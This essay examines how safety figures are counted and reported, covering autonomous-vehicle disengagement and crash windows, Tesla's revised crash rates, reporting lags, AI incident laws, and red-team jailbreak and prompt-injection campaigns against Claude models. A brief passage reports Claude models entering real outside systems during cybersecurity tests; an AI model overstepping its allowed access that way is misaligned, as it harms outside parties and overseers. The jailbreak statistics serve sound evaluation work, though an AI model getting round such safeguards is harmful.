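Companies now have to report their deployment driving and its mileage, which removes the largest gap in the old reports. Shorter reporting periods also let readers see changes during the year. Under the old annual rule, a disengagement in December 2024 did not become public until February 2026. Three monthly reports cover the same period as one quarterly report, so an analyst can compare a company's test mileage with its deployment mileage over the same period.

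The hard-braking rule depends least on a company's judgement, because a sensor can apply it. But it leaves out slower city streets, where pedestrians are common. If a city lowers a street's limit from 35 to 30 miles per hour, hard braking there is no longer counted. Hard-braking reports also stop when a car moves from testing to deployment, as disengagement reports did.

Deciding what counts as a system failure still requires judgement. In its statement of reasons, the California DMV says the change should prevent overreporting of routine deactivations, and it describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, even a precautionary one. Yet according to the department's explanation of the original definition, quoted in Waymo's 2016 filing, that definition was supposed to keep companies from reporting "each common or routine disengagement". The department and the companies evidently didn't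 settle on one reading in twelve years. The new definition could also be read in different ways. If a car misjudges where a cyclist is going and the test driver takes over, one company might call it a malfunction, while another might call it a mistake by a system that was working normally.

The definition of immobilisation also seems to exclude a car that blocks a junction for twenty minutes and then drives off by itself. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped on the streets because the traffic signals were out. The Assembly's paper cites this incident when explaining the new reports, but also notes that the cars eventually finished their trips and returned to their depot.

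Monthly counts will often be too small to show much. Zoox had 20 disengagements in 2025, an average of 1.7 a month. At a constant rate, about 19% of months would have none, and the chance of at least one month without any in a year is 92%. System failures should be even rarer if the new definition works as intended, so monthly reports will give companies more failure-free months to advertise. SFCTA's framework would instead judge companies over a predetermined number of miles.

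Short periods are also more sensitive to where the cars drive. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. The company had stopped using freeways for more than two months and returned to them gradually from the end of July. In November it paused driverless freeway rides again, nationwide, after incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). So Waymo's mix of roads will differ from one quarter to the next.

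The share of Waymo's miles without a passenger also rose, from 41% in the second quarter to 48% in the third. A quarterly fall in immobilisations or crashes per mile could come from such changes in driving rather than better software. But these changes don't affect every measure. Waymo's remote staff helped its cars 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters.

The biggest loss is continuity, because California did not have companies report both disengagements and the new measures for a trial period, so one series cannot be converted into the other. This repeated Apple's mistake across a whole state. The last disengagement reports end on 30 November 2025, and monthly filing under the new rules began on 26 August 2026. Neither kind of report appears to cover the months between.

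Companies with deployment permits had to file their first quarterly reports by 30 September 2026. These apparently covered the quarter that ended that day, which left no time to add late information. By early December, the DMV did not appear to have published any data from the reports, so outsiders couldn't yet use them to check a company's claims.

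## Deciding which incidents are counted

Counting an automated system's crashes requires deciding whether the system was driving. Drivers often grab the wheel just before a crash, and sometimes the system disengages first. Companies and regulators therefore count a crash if the system was active at any time in the last few seconds before impact, and the number of seconds they choose affects the crash rate.

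### Five seconds or thirty

Tesla sells two driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Both need a human driver to watch the road. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, attributes a collision to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before it. Tesla says this allows for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control. It used the same five-second window for Autopilot, according to a statement quoted in InsideEVs' *Tesla Vehicle Safety Report Q2 2021*.

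The Standing General Order, under which companies report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), uses a window of 30 seconds before the crash. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), also treats a system as engaged if the driver tried and failed to switch it on during that window. The two rules also differ on how serious a crash must be to count.

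| | Tesla's published rates | Order, driver assistance | Order, automated driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System active within | 5 seconds | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Crashes that count | Airbag or similar restraint deployed ("major"), or speed changed by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds ("minor") | Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployed, or pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | The same, plus towed vehicles and many crashes with only property damage |

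In 2021, NHTSA began examining crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles parked at the scene of an earlier accident. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that in 16 such crashes, Autopilot stopped controlling the car an average of less than one second before impact. A rule that counted only crashes with Autopilot active at impact could have missed most of them. Tesla's five-second rule would count at least 13, because the 16 intervals add up to less than 16 seconds, so no more than three can be five seconds or longer.

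Other kinds of crash can happen longer after Autopilot is switched off. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reviews 446 crashes in detail, including 55 in which the driver seems to have switched off Autopilot's steering by accident, often without noticing, while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of them, the crash came less than five seconds later. The other 12 apparently came later or had no clear timing, so Tesla's five-second rule could leave out up to about a fifth of this group. Those 12 are only about 3% of the 446 crashes, but the review covered crashes in which someone had alleged that Autopilot was in use, so it is a poor guide to how often people crash 20 seconds after switching the system off.

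Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of automated vehicles, argues that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger. In *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025), he expects a 30-second window to reveal more crashes that FSD may have contributed to.

A longer window also includes more crashes unrelated to the system. Suppose drivers use a system for ten miles at a time and then drive manually at 30 miles per hour. They cover a quarter of a mile in 30 seconds, so the 30-second rule adds the crashes from that quarter mile to every ten miles of system driving. If manual driving has twice the system's crash rate, this raises the system's measured rate by 5%, compared with less than 1% under a five-second rule. If drivers use the system for only two miles at a time, the 30-second rule raises it by 25%.

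Neither window is right for every purpose. NHTSA is looking for defects, so it can accept some irrelevant crashes and read the details. A company comparing crash rates has more reason to exclude them. Publishing the count for several windows, such as 5, 10 and 30 seconds, would be the best solution. Tesla has the vehicle data to do this, and readers could then see whether the choice matters.

Remote driving raises a similar problem. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post on a blog critical of Tesla, describes five crashes in which a remote operator was driving one of Tesla's robotaxis. Tesla still reported its system as engaged in all five. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not continue before the operator took over. Counting only crashes in which the system was steering at impact would exclude all five and lower the number of robotaxi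 crashes reported since July 2025 from 43 to 38, a 12% drop, even though the system's failure to continue was part of the events leading to at least four of them.

### Crashes the company never hears about

Tesla's rates come from data that its cars send automatically. NHTSA found that the company does not learn of every Autopilot crash, even severe ones, because a car may have no mobile signal or may lose its antenna in the impact. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said the damage had kept the data from arriving.

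The severity threshold removes far more crashes. Tesla mostly receives data when an airbag or similar device deploys, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. A collision with a pedestrian could easily fall below both of Tesla's thresholds. If a two-tonne car hits a 75-kilogram person at 50 km/h, the impact itself slows the car by only about 2 km/h. That crash counts under the Standing General Order whatever happens to the car.

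These gaps partly cancel out when Tesla compares FSD with people driving its own cars, because the same sensors record both, but not when it compares FSD with all US drivers. Tesla calculates the national benchmark by dividing the nation's total mileage by the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Koopman points out that this count includes crashes without an airbag deployment, which Tesla leaves out of its own count of major collisions. If half of the vehicles in the national count had no deployment, the benchmark crash rate would be twice as high as a comparable one.

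Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the most direct and statistically valid. Koopman calculated from the November 2025 report that FSD covered 8.9 million miles per major collision. That is 5.9 times the US average, but only 1.8 times the figure for people driving Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Koopman doubts even the smaller number, partly because people may choose to use FSD on easier roads.

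### When the incident rule changes

NHTSA changed its incident rule on 16 June 2025, when the third amendment of the Standing General Order took effect.

Previously, companies had to report every crash of an automated vehicle that caused any property damage. They now report a crash with only property damage if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, they report it only in certain cases, such as when no other vehicle was involved or when the automated vehicle struck something. If another driver rolls into a stopped Waymo and scratches the bumper, the crash probably no longer counts, although it still would if the Waymo had rolled into the other car.

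Waymo (2025) stopped publishing one of its comparisons with human drivers as a result. The comparison covered crashes with any property damage or injury, and no human benchmark excludes minor crashes based on who hit whom. If Waymo had continued it, its crash rate would have fallen against an unchanged benchmark even if its cars drove no better. Waymo also considered this benchmark the least reliable one available because many people never report minor crashes. It still publishes comparisons for injuries and airbag deployments because those crashes are still reportable.

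The amendment also narrowed the rule for driver assistance. MalaysiaNow's *Tesla driver-assistance involved in 273 US crashes, says report* describes the earlier rule, which included crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. Towing alone no longer makes such a crash reportable. Two companies involved in the same crash also generally no longer both have to report it, which reduces the number of reports but not the number of crashes. NHTSA keeps the data from before and after the amendment in separate files, which makes it harder to join the two series by mistake.

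Companies also change their own rules for counting incidents. In October 2024, Waymo began reading the case material for crashes whose reports did not say how severe an injury was, which added eight crashes to its injury count. Waymo documents such changes in its release notes and keeps the old data files available, so anyone can recalculate the earlier figures.

### Tesla's revised history

Tesla made a larger change with much less explanation. From 2018 it published quarterly crash rates for three kinds of driving:

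- with Autopilot
- without Autopilot but with active safety features
- without either

In 2021, Tesla merged the last two categories for new quarters. In January 2023, after about a year without a report, it replaced all its past figures. Kane (2023) noticed at the time, in *Tesla Safety Report Returns*, that the figures for 2018 to 2021 had changed.

Goodall (2024), in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*, recovered the old figures from the Internet Archive and compared them with the new ones. Tesla had said it was removing duplicate crashes, crashes in which no airbag or other restraint deployed, and invalid mileage. Autopilot's revised crash rates were 3.6% lower on average, but changes in individual quarters ranged from an 11% fall to a 13% rise.

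The figures for driving without Autopilot are harder to explain. Merging two categories should give a rate between the two original rates, and closer to that of the category with more miles. Emergency braking turns on automatically at the start of every drive in a Tesla, so nearly all driving should belong in the category with safety features. Yet the merged rate is close to the rate for driving without those features.

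| Crashes per 100 million miles | First quarter of 2020 | First quarter of 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autopilot, original | 21.4 | 23.9 |
| Autopilot, revised | 20.6 | 21.6 |
| No Autopilot, with safety features, original | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| No Autopilot, without safety features, original | 64.1 | 102.2 |
| No Autopilot, revised | 61.3 | 101.6 |

The share of miles with safety features follows from the three rates. For early 2020 it is

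(64.1 − 61.3) / (64.1 − 44.1) = 14%

This would mean Teslas drove about six times as far without any active safety features as with them, which Goodall considers highly unlikely. In eight of the 11 quarters, the calculation gives an impossible answer because the merged rate is higher than both rates it should combine.

Goodall considers several explanations. Tesla may have counted a drive as having safety features only if all of them were running. No drive would then qualify, because some features work only below 10 miles per hour and others only above 40. Tesla may also have used some other classification that outsiders can't reconstruct, or some data may be missing from the revised figures. The correct explanation can't be determined from the published numbers.

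The revision made Autopilot look much better. In the original figures for early 2021, the crash rate for driving with safety features but without Autopilot was twice the rate with Autopilot. In the revised figures, which covered the same cars, roads and dates, the rate without Autopilot was 4.7 times the rate with it.

Tesla now publishes separate figures for FSD. They use a rolling twelve-month window, updated every quarter, according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. Motorhead reports that by November 2026 Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. The new report separates highways from other roads and again distinguishes manual driving with safety features from manual driving without them. But the category without them now consists of old cars, mainly early Model S and Model X vehicles built before Tesla offered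 these features, so it can't serve as a continuation of the 2018 series.

### Incidents that arrive late

Reporting lag makes the newest part of any record look too safe. Suppose a company knows from experience that 60% of a quarter's incidents are on file a month after the quarter ends. If there are 30 on file now, the best estimate of the final count is

30 / 0.60 = 50

The count is still subject to chance. The 95% Poisson interval for a count of 30 is about 20 to 43, and dividing both ends by 0.60 gives 34 to 71 incidents. The uncertainty is larger than this range because the 60% is also an estimate.

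Without this correction, a system that never changes can appear to improve steadily. In the table, every quarter has 50 incidents.

| Quarter | Share filed so far | Incidents on record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three quarters before the latest | 100% | 50 |
| Two quarters before | 96% | 48 |
| One quarter before | 84% | 42 |
| Latest | 60% | 30 |

The record shows a 40% fall in nine months. Next quarter it will again show a new low at the end and higher figures for the quarters before it.

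To estimate the share filed, an analyst needs old copies of the record, which show how many of an earlier quarter's incidents had been filed after the same amount of time. The method fails if the speed of filing changes. If the company in the example improves its filing system so that 90% of incidents are filed within a month, it will have 45 on file instead of 30. An analyst who still divides by 0.60 will estimate 75 incidents and report that safety has sharply worsened.

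Companies sometimes report crashes long after they happen. One of the emergency-vehicle crashes in NHTSA's Autopilot investigation happened in 2020, but the report under the Standing General Order came only in March 2022. In August 2025 the agency began looking into numerous reports that Tesla had filed several months or more after the crashes. According to Claims Journal (2025), the rules generally allowed one or five days after a company learned of a crash. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and told NHTSA that it had fixed the fault. NHTSA followed up with a formal request, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

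Reporting lags also differ between companies. Operators of driverless fleets usually learn of a crash at once. Makers of privately owned cars may learn of one only when the owner complains, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that they may never learn of it. A company with good vehicle data can therefore appear more dangerous than one that relies on its customers to report crashes.

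A recent high count is more trustworthy than a recent low one, because late reports usually raise counts. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, reported in September that Tesla had a record 236 driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. Late reports are unlikely to undo that record, and Tesla set it under a narrower reporting rule than the one before June 2025. But the record is for the number of crashes, not the crash rate, and FSD mileage on Tesla's newest hardware in North America grew about 4.5-fold from 2024 to 2025 alone.

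The simplest remedy is to wait before publishing. Waymo published its figures through the end of June 2025 in mid-September, eleven weeks later, using a file NHTSA had released in August.

### Yearly counts of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI, relies on people to notice and submit incidents. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reports the database's yearly totals. The 2024 edition gave 123 incidents for 2023. The 2025 edition gave 233 for 2024 and reported a 56.4% increase, which implies a total of 149 for 2023. The count for 2023 had grown by about a fifth between editions, presumably because people kept adding incidents from that year.

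The 56.4% increase compares the first count of incidents for 2024, 233, with a count for 2023 that had risen from 123 to 149 as incidents were added over an extra year. Comparing the first counts for both years gives an increase of 89%. If the 2024 count also grows by a fifth, it will reach about 282, which is 89% more than 149. The usual comparison, between a first count and a revised one, therefore understates the growth, as long as the lag in adding incidents stays about the same.

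The 89% increase in recorded incidents doesn't mean AI became 89% more dangerous, because the database doesn't measure exposure and far more people used AI in 2024 than in 2023. Journalists also wrote more about AI, so submitters could find more incidents. Dividing the incident count by the number of users would still mix changes in harm with changes in attention.

The lag is most misleading for a year that has just ended or is still under way. Anyone who compares the 2026 total as of December 2026 with the finished total for 2025 will probably find less growth than there was, or even a decline.

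### Weekly shares and yearly shares

Some safety figures count people rather than events, and the length of the window affects these figures differently. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

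This is a prevalence, the share of people affected during a period. One can't turn it into a yearly share without knowing whether the same people appear every week. In a stable population of users,

yearly share = weekly share × 52 / average number of weeks in which an affected person shows signs

| Weeks with signs per affected person | Share of users affected in a year | People, out of 800 million |
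| --- | --- | --- |
| 52 | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| 12 | 0.65% | 5.2 million |
| 4 | 1.95% | 15.6 million |
| 1 | 7.8% | 62 million |

If every user had the same 0.15% chance each week, independently of earlier weeks, some would be affected more than once, and 7.5% would be affected at least once over the year. The true share is probably well inside the range, since a crisis often lasts more than a week but seldom a whole year. Users also join and leave during the year, so the number of different people affected could be higher than the table indicates.

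The two ends of the range call for different responses. If the same 1.2 million people are in crisis all year, the company sees their accounts repeatedly and has many chances to help. If 62 million people are each in crisis for one week, it has to recognise the signs the first time. The 0.15% is a weekly figure, so comparing it with a health survey that asks people about the past twelve months would wrongly suggest that ChatGPT's users are unusually healthy.

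OpenAI could narrow the range by counting how many different accounts show signs over a month and over a year. Detection errors would still matter because the condition is so rare. If the company's method wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 each week, a third of the 0.15% would be false alarms. Over a year, false alarms could affect many more people, since the method may wrongly flag different users each week.

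### When it happened, when someone noticed, when the public heard

An incident has at least three dates: the day it occurred, the day the company discovered it, and the day the company disclosed it. A count can use any of them, and they are easy to confuse. In October 2024, Waymo corrected the dates of three crashes in its data because it had listed the day it received notice instead of the day of the crash.

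An AI incident may be disclosed long after it occurred, because a model can do something harmful during a test without anyone reading the logs. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. A chart by date of disclosure would show a sudden burst of four incidents in the third quarter of 2026, whenever they had occurred. If the same incidents were charted by date of occurrence, they might appear as a slow accumulation or fall in a single month.

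Once a company knows about one incident, it will usually search its old records for others. The period it searches, called the look-back period, is then the evaluation window. Suppose a company searches the past six months of tests and finds four incidents. If it had been testing in the same way for two years, one would expect about 12 more in the 18 months it did not search. A statement that the company "found four incidents" sounds like a total for all its testing, but it covers only those six months.

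The search can also miss incidents inside its window. If it detects 80% of them, finding four suggests that there were five. If it finds none in 100,000 test runs, the rule of three has to use the 80,000 runs it effectively checked, which raises the upper bound from 3 to 3.75 incidents per 100,000 runs. A useful disclosure would give the dates searched, the number of runs, and an estimate of how many incidents the search would miss.

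It would also help to say when monitoring began or improved. A company that starts reading its logs properly will find more incidents at first, even if its models are behaving better. Sorting incidents by when they occurred removes only part of this effect, because old logs may be incomplete or deleted.

### Which date starts the legal clock

Laws on incident reporting set deadlines in days, but in the main ones the deadline runs from when the company learns of the incident. The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most advanced models.

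| Rule | Incident | Latest report | Clock starts when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standing General Order | Severe crash | 5 days | Company receives notice of the crash |
| Standing General Order | Less severe crash of an automated vehicle | 15th of the next month | Company receives notice of the crash |
| EU AI Act | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Provider or deployer becomes aware |
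| EU AI Act | Death | 10 days | Provider or deployer becomes aware |
| EU AI Act | Most other serious incidents | 15 days | Provider or deployer becomes aware |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Developer discovers the incident |
| SB 53 | Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Developer discovers that risk |

The EU deadlines are outer limits. A provider must generally report as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires reports "without undue delay", and the accompanying code of practice sets periods of 2 to 15 days, starting when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

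A company can meet all of these deadlines and still report an incident a year after it happened, if it took that long to notice. This discourages companies from looking for incidents, since those that don't look have less to report. NHTSA's order deals with this best. It defines notice as information from any source, including news reports, customer complaints and lawsuits, whether or not the company has verified it, so a company can't postpone the deadline by investigating first. But the definition doesn't help with a crash that the company never hears about.

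Regulators could show the lag between incidents and reports by publishing both dates. NHTSA's public files give the month of each crash and the month the company first reported it, so anyone can estimate how complete the data for the latest months are. SB 53 does not require the public figures to include these dates. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed since its previous report. An incident from 2026 that a developer discovers in 2027 would appear in a later summary, where a reader could easily mistake it for a new one.

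## Reporting a red-team campaign

Developers run red-team campaigns to find failures before they cause harm, and often sum up the result in one line, such as "no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours". A jailbreak gets a model to answer a request that its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a set of such requests.

To interpret that sentence, a reader also needs:

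- the opening and closing dates
- the number of people, and what they had to do to be counted
- the hours they spent, and how the developer measured them
- the number of attempts
- the version of the model and of its safeguards
- any repairs during the campaign
- the success criterion
- the rule for ending the campaign

### Two campaigns with different results

Anthropic guards some of its Claude models with Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate models that check what users ask and what Claude writes, and block material that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two campaigns against them: an invitation-only bounty programme, which paid people for successful attacks, and a public challenge. The table also includes the number of people invited to the bounty programme, taken from the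 research paper *Constitutional Classifiers* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025).

| | Bounty programme | Public challenge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | Two months, exact dates not in the announcement | 3 to 10 February 2025 |
| People | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 |
| Hours | Over 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| Attempts | Not in the announcement | Over 300,000 chats |
| Version | Prototype classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Later classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
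| Repairs | Not in the announcement | None |
| Success criterion | Detailed answers to all ten questions with one method | Detailed answers to all eight questions with one method |
| End | Rule not in the announcement | Fixed in advance |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, plus one borderline case |

In the first five days of the public challenge, no participant got through all eight questions. Four did on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. If Anthropic had planned a five-day challenge, it would have reported a second campaign without a universal jailbreak.

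The successes late in the campaign may have come from practice, extra effort or chance. On the third day Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000, which may have led participants to work harder. Reporting how many hours participants spent each day would help readers judge whether effort increased.

The two results are less contradictory than they sound. If people find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, they have a 44% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours. The conditions also differed. In the public challenge, an automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, while participants in the bounty programme could resubmit a report only once for most of the programme. The prototype was also very strict, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic.

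In a 2026 post, Anthropic wrote that its bounty programme had found one universal jailbreak. On its 2025 page, it had reported none from the bounty programme and one from the public challenge, so the later post seems to have combined the two results.

### Who counts, and what counts as success

In the bounty programme, Sharma and colleagues counted people as active if they had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. For the public challenge, Anthropic's chart shows that 339 people passed the first question, so the count of participants apparently leaves out everyone who tried that question and failed.

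Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours by dividing the usage logs into short blocks of time and counting a person as working in any block that contained a query. They set the block length so that the estimates would match the hours that 69 participants reported in a survey. Their best estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so "over 3,000" is a cautious summary. They warn that participants may have overstated their hours.

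The success criterion matters more. In the bounty programme, an answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 submitted reports met this standard on all ten questions, but nine met it on more than six. A later Anthropic paper defines a "high-risk vulnerability" as an attack that succeeds on more than five of eight questions. Requiring the same share in the bounty programme would raise its number of successful reports from zero to nine. Under a stricter standard, which required answers as detailed as those from a model without safeguards, no report succeeded on more than five questions.

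Sharma and colleagues also set aside one apparent universal jailbreak. A deployment error had let text through for a short while after a classifier flagged it, so they attributed the success to the deployment and not to the classifiers. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a real attacker would have benefited from the error, so a report on the safety of the whole product should count the jailbreak.

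Success rates also need a baseline. The researchers replayed a sample of the bounty programme's queries against several versions of the model. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training, about 14% against one with ordinary safety training alone, and 0.5% against one with both classifiers. The 14% rate on its own is weak evidence that ordinary safety training worked, because most of the queries would not have produced a sufficiently harmful answer from any model.

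Developers and attackers may also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 shortly after Anthropic released it in 2026, and the company replied that this was not a real jailbreak. A criterion published before the release makes such disputes easier to settle.

### What 3,000 clean hours can show

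The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, based on 3,000 hours without one. Using the best estimate of 4,720 hours lowers the bound to one per 1,600 hours. Both bounds assume that every hour had the same chance of success.

Suppose experts worked 100 of the 3,000 hours and would find a universal jailbreak every 100 hours on average, while the other participants had practically no chance of finding one. The campaign would have a 37% chance of finding nothing. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of one jailbreak per 1,000 hours, although an expert attacker needs only 100 hours on average. Applying the rule to the experts' hours alone gives a bound of one per 33 hours, which is far less reassuring but correct.

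The participants in the bounty programme ranged from motivated newcomers to professors and experienced contractors. A breakdown of hours by experience would let readers calculate a separate bound for the most skilled group.

Attackers learn from failed attempts, so how a campaign's hours are divided matters even when the participants are equally skilled. The bounty programme's 3,000 hours were spread over 183 people, or about 16 hours each. In a later Anthropic campaign, the universal jailbreaks took 27 hours each on average. If that is typical, many participants in the bounty programme may have stopped too early, and 30 people working 100 hours each would have been a harder test.

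Counting people instead of hours avoids part of this problem. If none of 183 people succeeded, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/183, or about 1.6%. In the public challenge, 1.2% of the counted participants got through all eight questions and 0.3% had a universal jailbreak. The 1.6% bound applies only to people like the volunteers making a similar effort, and a well-funded group may be very different.

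### Later campaigns and the time to find a jailbreak

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare four versions of Anthropic's classifiers. The table adds exact Poisson intervals.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | 95% interval | Universal jailbreaks in the campaign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 | 4 |
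| Classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 21 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 | 0 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. If the final system were no better than the previous generation, a split at least this favourable would still happen about 15% of the time. The corresponding figure for the second system is about 25%.

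Anthropic also changed the campaigns for the last two systems, replacing four of the eight questions and raising the top reward to $35,000. It also paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. That may have discouraged people from reporting partial successes, which count as high-risk vulnerabilities if they work on six or seven questions. The classifiers also protected different Claude models, though the researchers don't think this mattered much in comparing the first two systems.

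The campaign found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but a footnote in the paper reports that experts working outside the bounty programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The claim of "no universal jailbreak" is therefore true only of that campaign. A campaign report should mention any successful attacks from elsewhere that the developer knows about.

The final system's campaign took an estimated 1,736 hours. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate is one universal jailbreak per 580 hours, which is weaker than the bound from the first bounty programme. The newer system may well be much safer, but this campaign alone can't show it.

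Cunningham and colleagues also report how long successful attacks took to develop:

- The four universal jailbreaks of the previous generation took 27 hours on average.
- The one against the second system took 100 hours.
- High-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took 33 hours on average.
- The only one in the final system took 30 hours.

These averages leave out everyone who gave up. In the final system's campaign, the only person to succeed took 30 hours, but all the participants together worked 1,736 hours. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients have not relapsed by the end of a study. They use survival analysis, which counts each of those patients as having gone at least that long without a relapse. A red-team report could treat unsuccessful participants the same way if it gave the hours each of them worked.

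The paper also points out that the final system had the longest minimum discovery time of the four. But the minimum depends on the number of discoveries. If discovery times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 hours, the fastest of 13 discoveries takes only 2.3 hours on average. A system with one discovery would average 30 hours and look much harder to break, even if its discovery times followed the same distribution. The paper acknowledges that measures other than the rate per query depend more heavily on the amount of testing.

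### One attempt or a hundred

An attack success rate can be either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of targets on which the attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. A target here is one forbidden action or piece of information in one test scenario. The two rates differ greatly for Claude Opus 4.5.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes how the company tested the model, includes results from a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. Part of the benchmark tests prompt injection, in which text from an outsider takes control of an AI agent. The card charts the attacks' success rates after one, ten and 100 attempts, which The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives as 4.7%, 33.6% and 63%.

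VentureBeat presents the same three numbers as coding results, but the card has a separate coding test. In that test, the rates were 0.3% for one attempt and 10.0% for 200 attempts with extended thinking, and 0.7% and 17.5% without it.

If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, p = 4.7%, then k = 100 attempts would succeed at least once 99% of the time, far above the reported 63%. The main reason for the gap is probably that targets differ in difficulty. The last column of the table shows the results if attempts succeed 7.5% of the time against 63% of the targets and never against the other 37%.

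| Attempts | Reported | Every target equally hard | Two kinds of target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The two-part model fits the published figures well, but so do other models. Suppose each attempt has a 7.9% chance of success against 59% of the targets and a 0.1% chance against the rest. This also gives success rates of about 4.7%, 34% and 63% after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, it predicts 85%, while the original model, which treats the remaining targets as unbreakable, stays at 63%. The published figures don't show whether those targets are impossible to break or just very hard. The curve would also flatten if attempts resembled one another, because an attack that has failed once will probably fail again.

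Converting a single-attempt failure rate into a 100-attempt rate requires knowing how difficulty varies across targets. For example, model A might fail on 5% of attempts against every target, while model B fails on half of the attempts against one target in five and never on the others. The expected share of targets on which the model fails at least once is then 5% for A and 10% for B after one attempt per target, but 99% for A and 20% for B after 100. Comparing one developer's single-attempt figure with another's 100-attempt figure could therefore put the models in either order.

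Which figure is more useful depends on the threat. An attacker who sends the same message to a million users gets roughly one attempt at each, while one determined to break into a single company's system can try thousands of times. Anthropic warns in the card that determined attackers with enough time will probably do better than the benchmark suggests.

The number of targets matters as much as the number of attempts. In the card's test of computer use, an automated attacker had 200 attempts and never succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking. The other 200-attempt success rates in that test, 14.3%, 28.6%, 85.7% and 92.9%, are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the test had only 14 targets. If so, the 95% upper bound on the attacker's success rate is about 19% of similar targets, however many attempts it made on each. Having so few targets would also explain why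 the rate for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose from 85.7% to 92.9% when Anthropic added safeguards, since the difference is a single target.

### The Gray Swan challenge

Gray Swan (2025) ran a public contest with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants tried to make AI agents based on 22 models break rules, such as those against revealing secret information or using a tool in a forbidden way. The organisers released 44 forbidden behaviours in four waves. The institute provided funding, helped calibrate the automated judging and reviewed all appeals by hand.

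Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and about 62,000 (3.5%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 1.47% (one per 68 chats) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 6.49% (one per 15) for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

These percentages are low even though participants broke every model many times on every behaviour. The top five participants each had 924 "unique breaks". If a unique break means one behaviour on one model, as the prize categories suggest, the maximum was 22 × 44 = 968, and each of those five people succeeded on 95% of the possible targets. The top ten participants accounted for at least 14% of all successes, so it is also misleading to treat every attempt as equally skilled.

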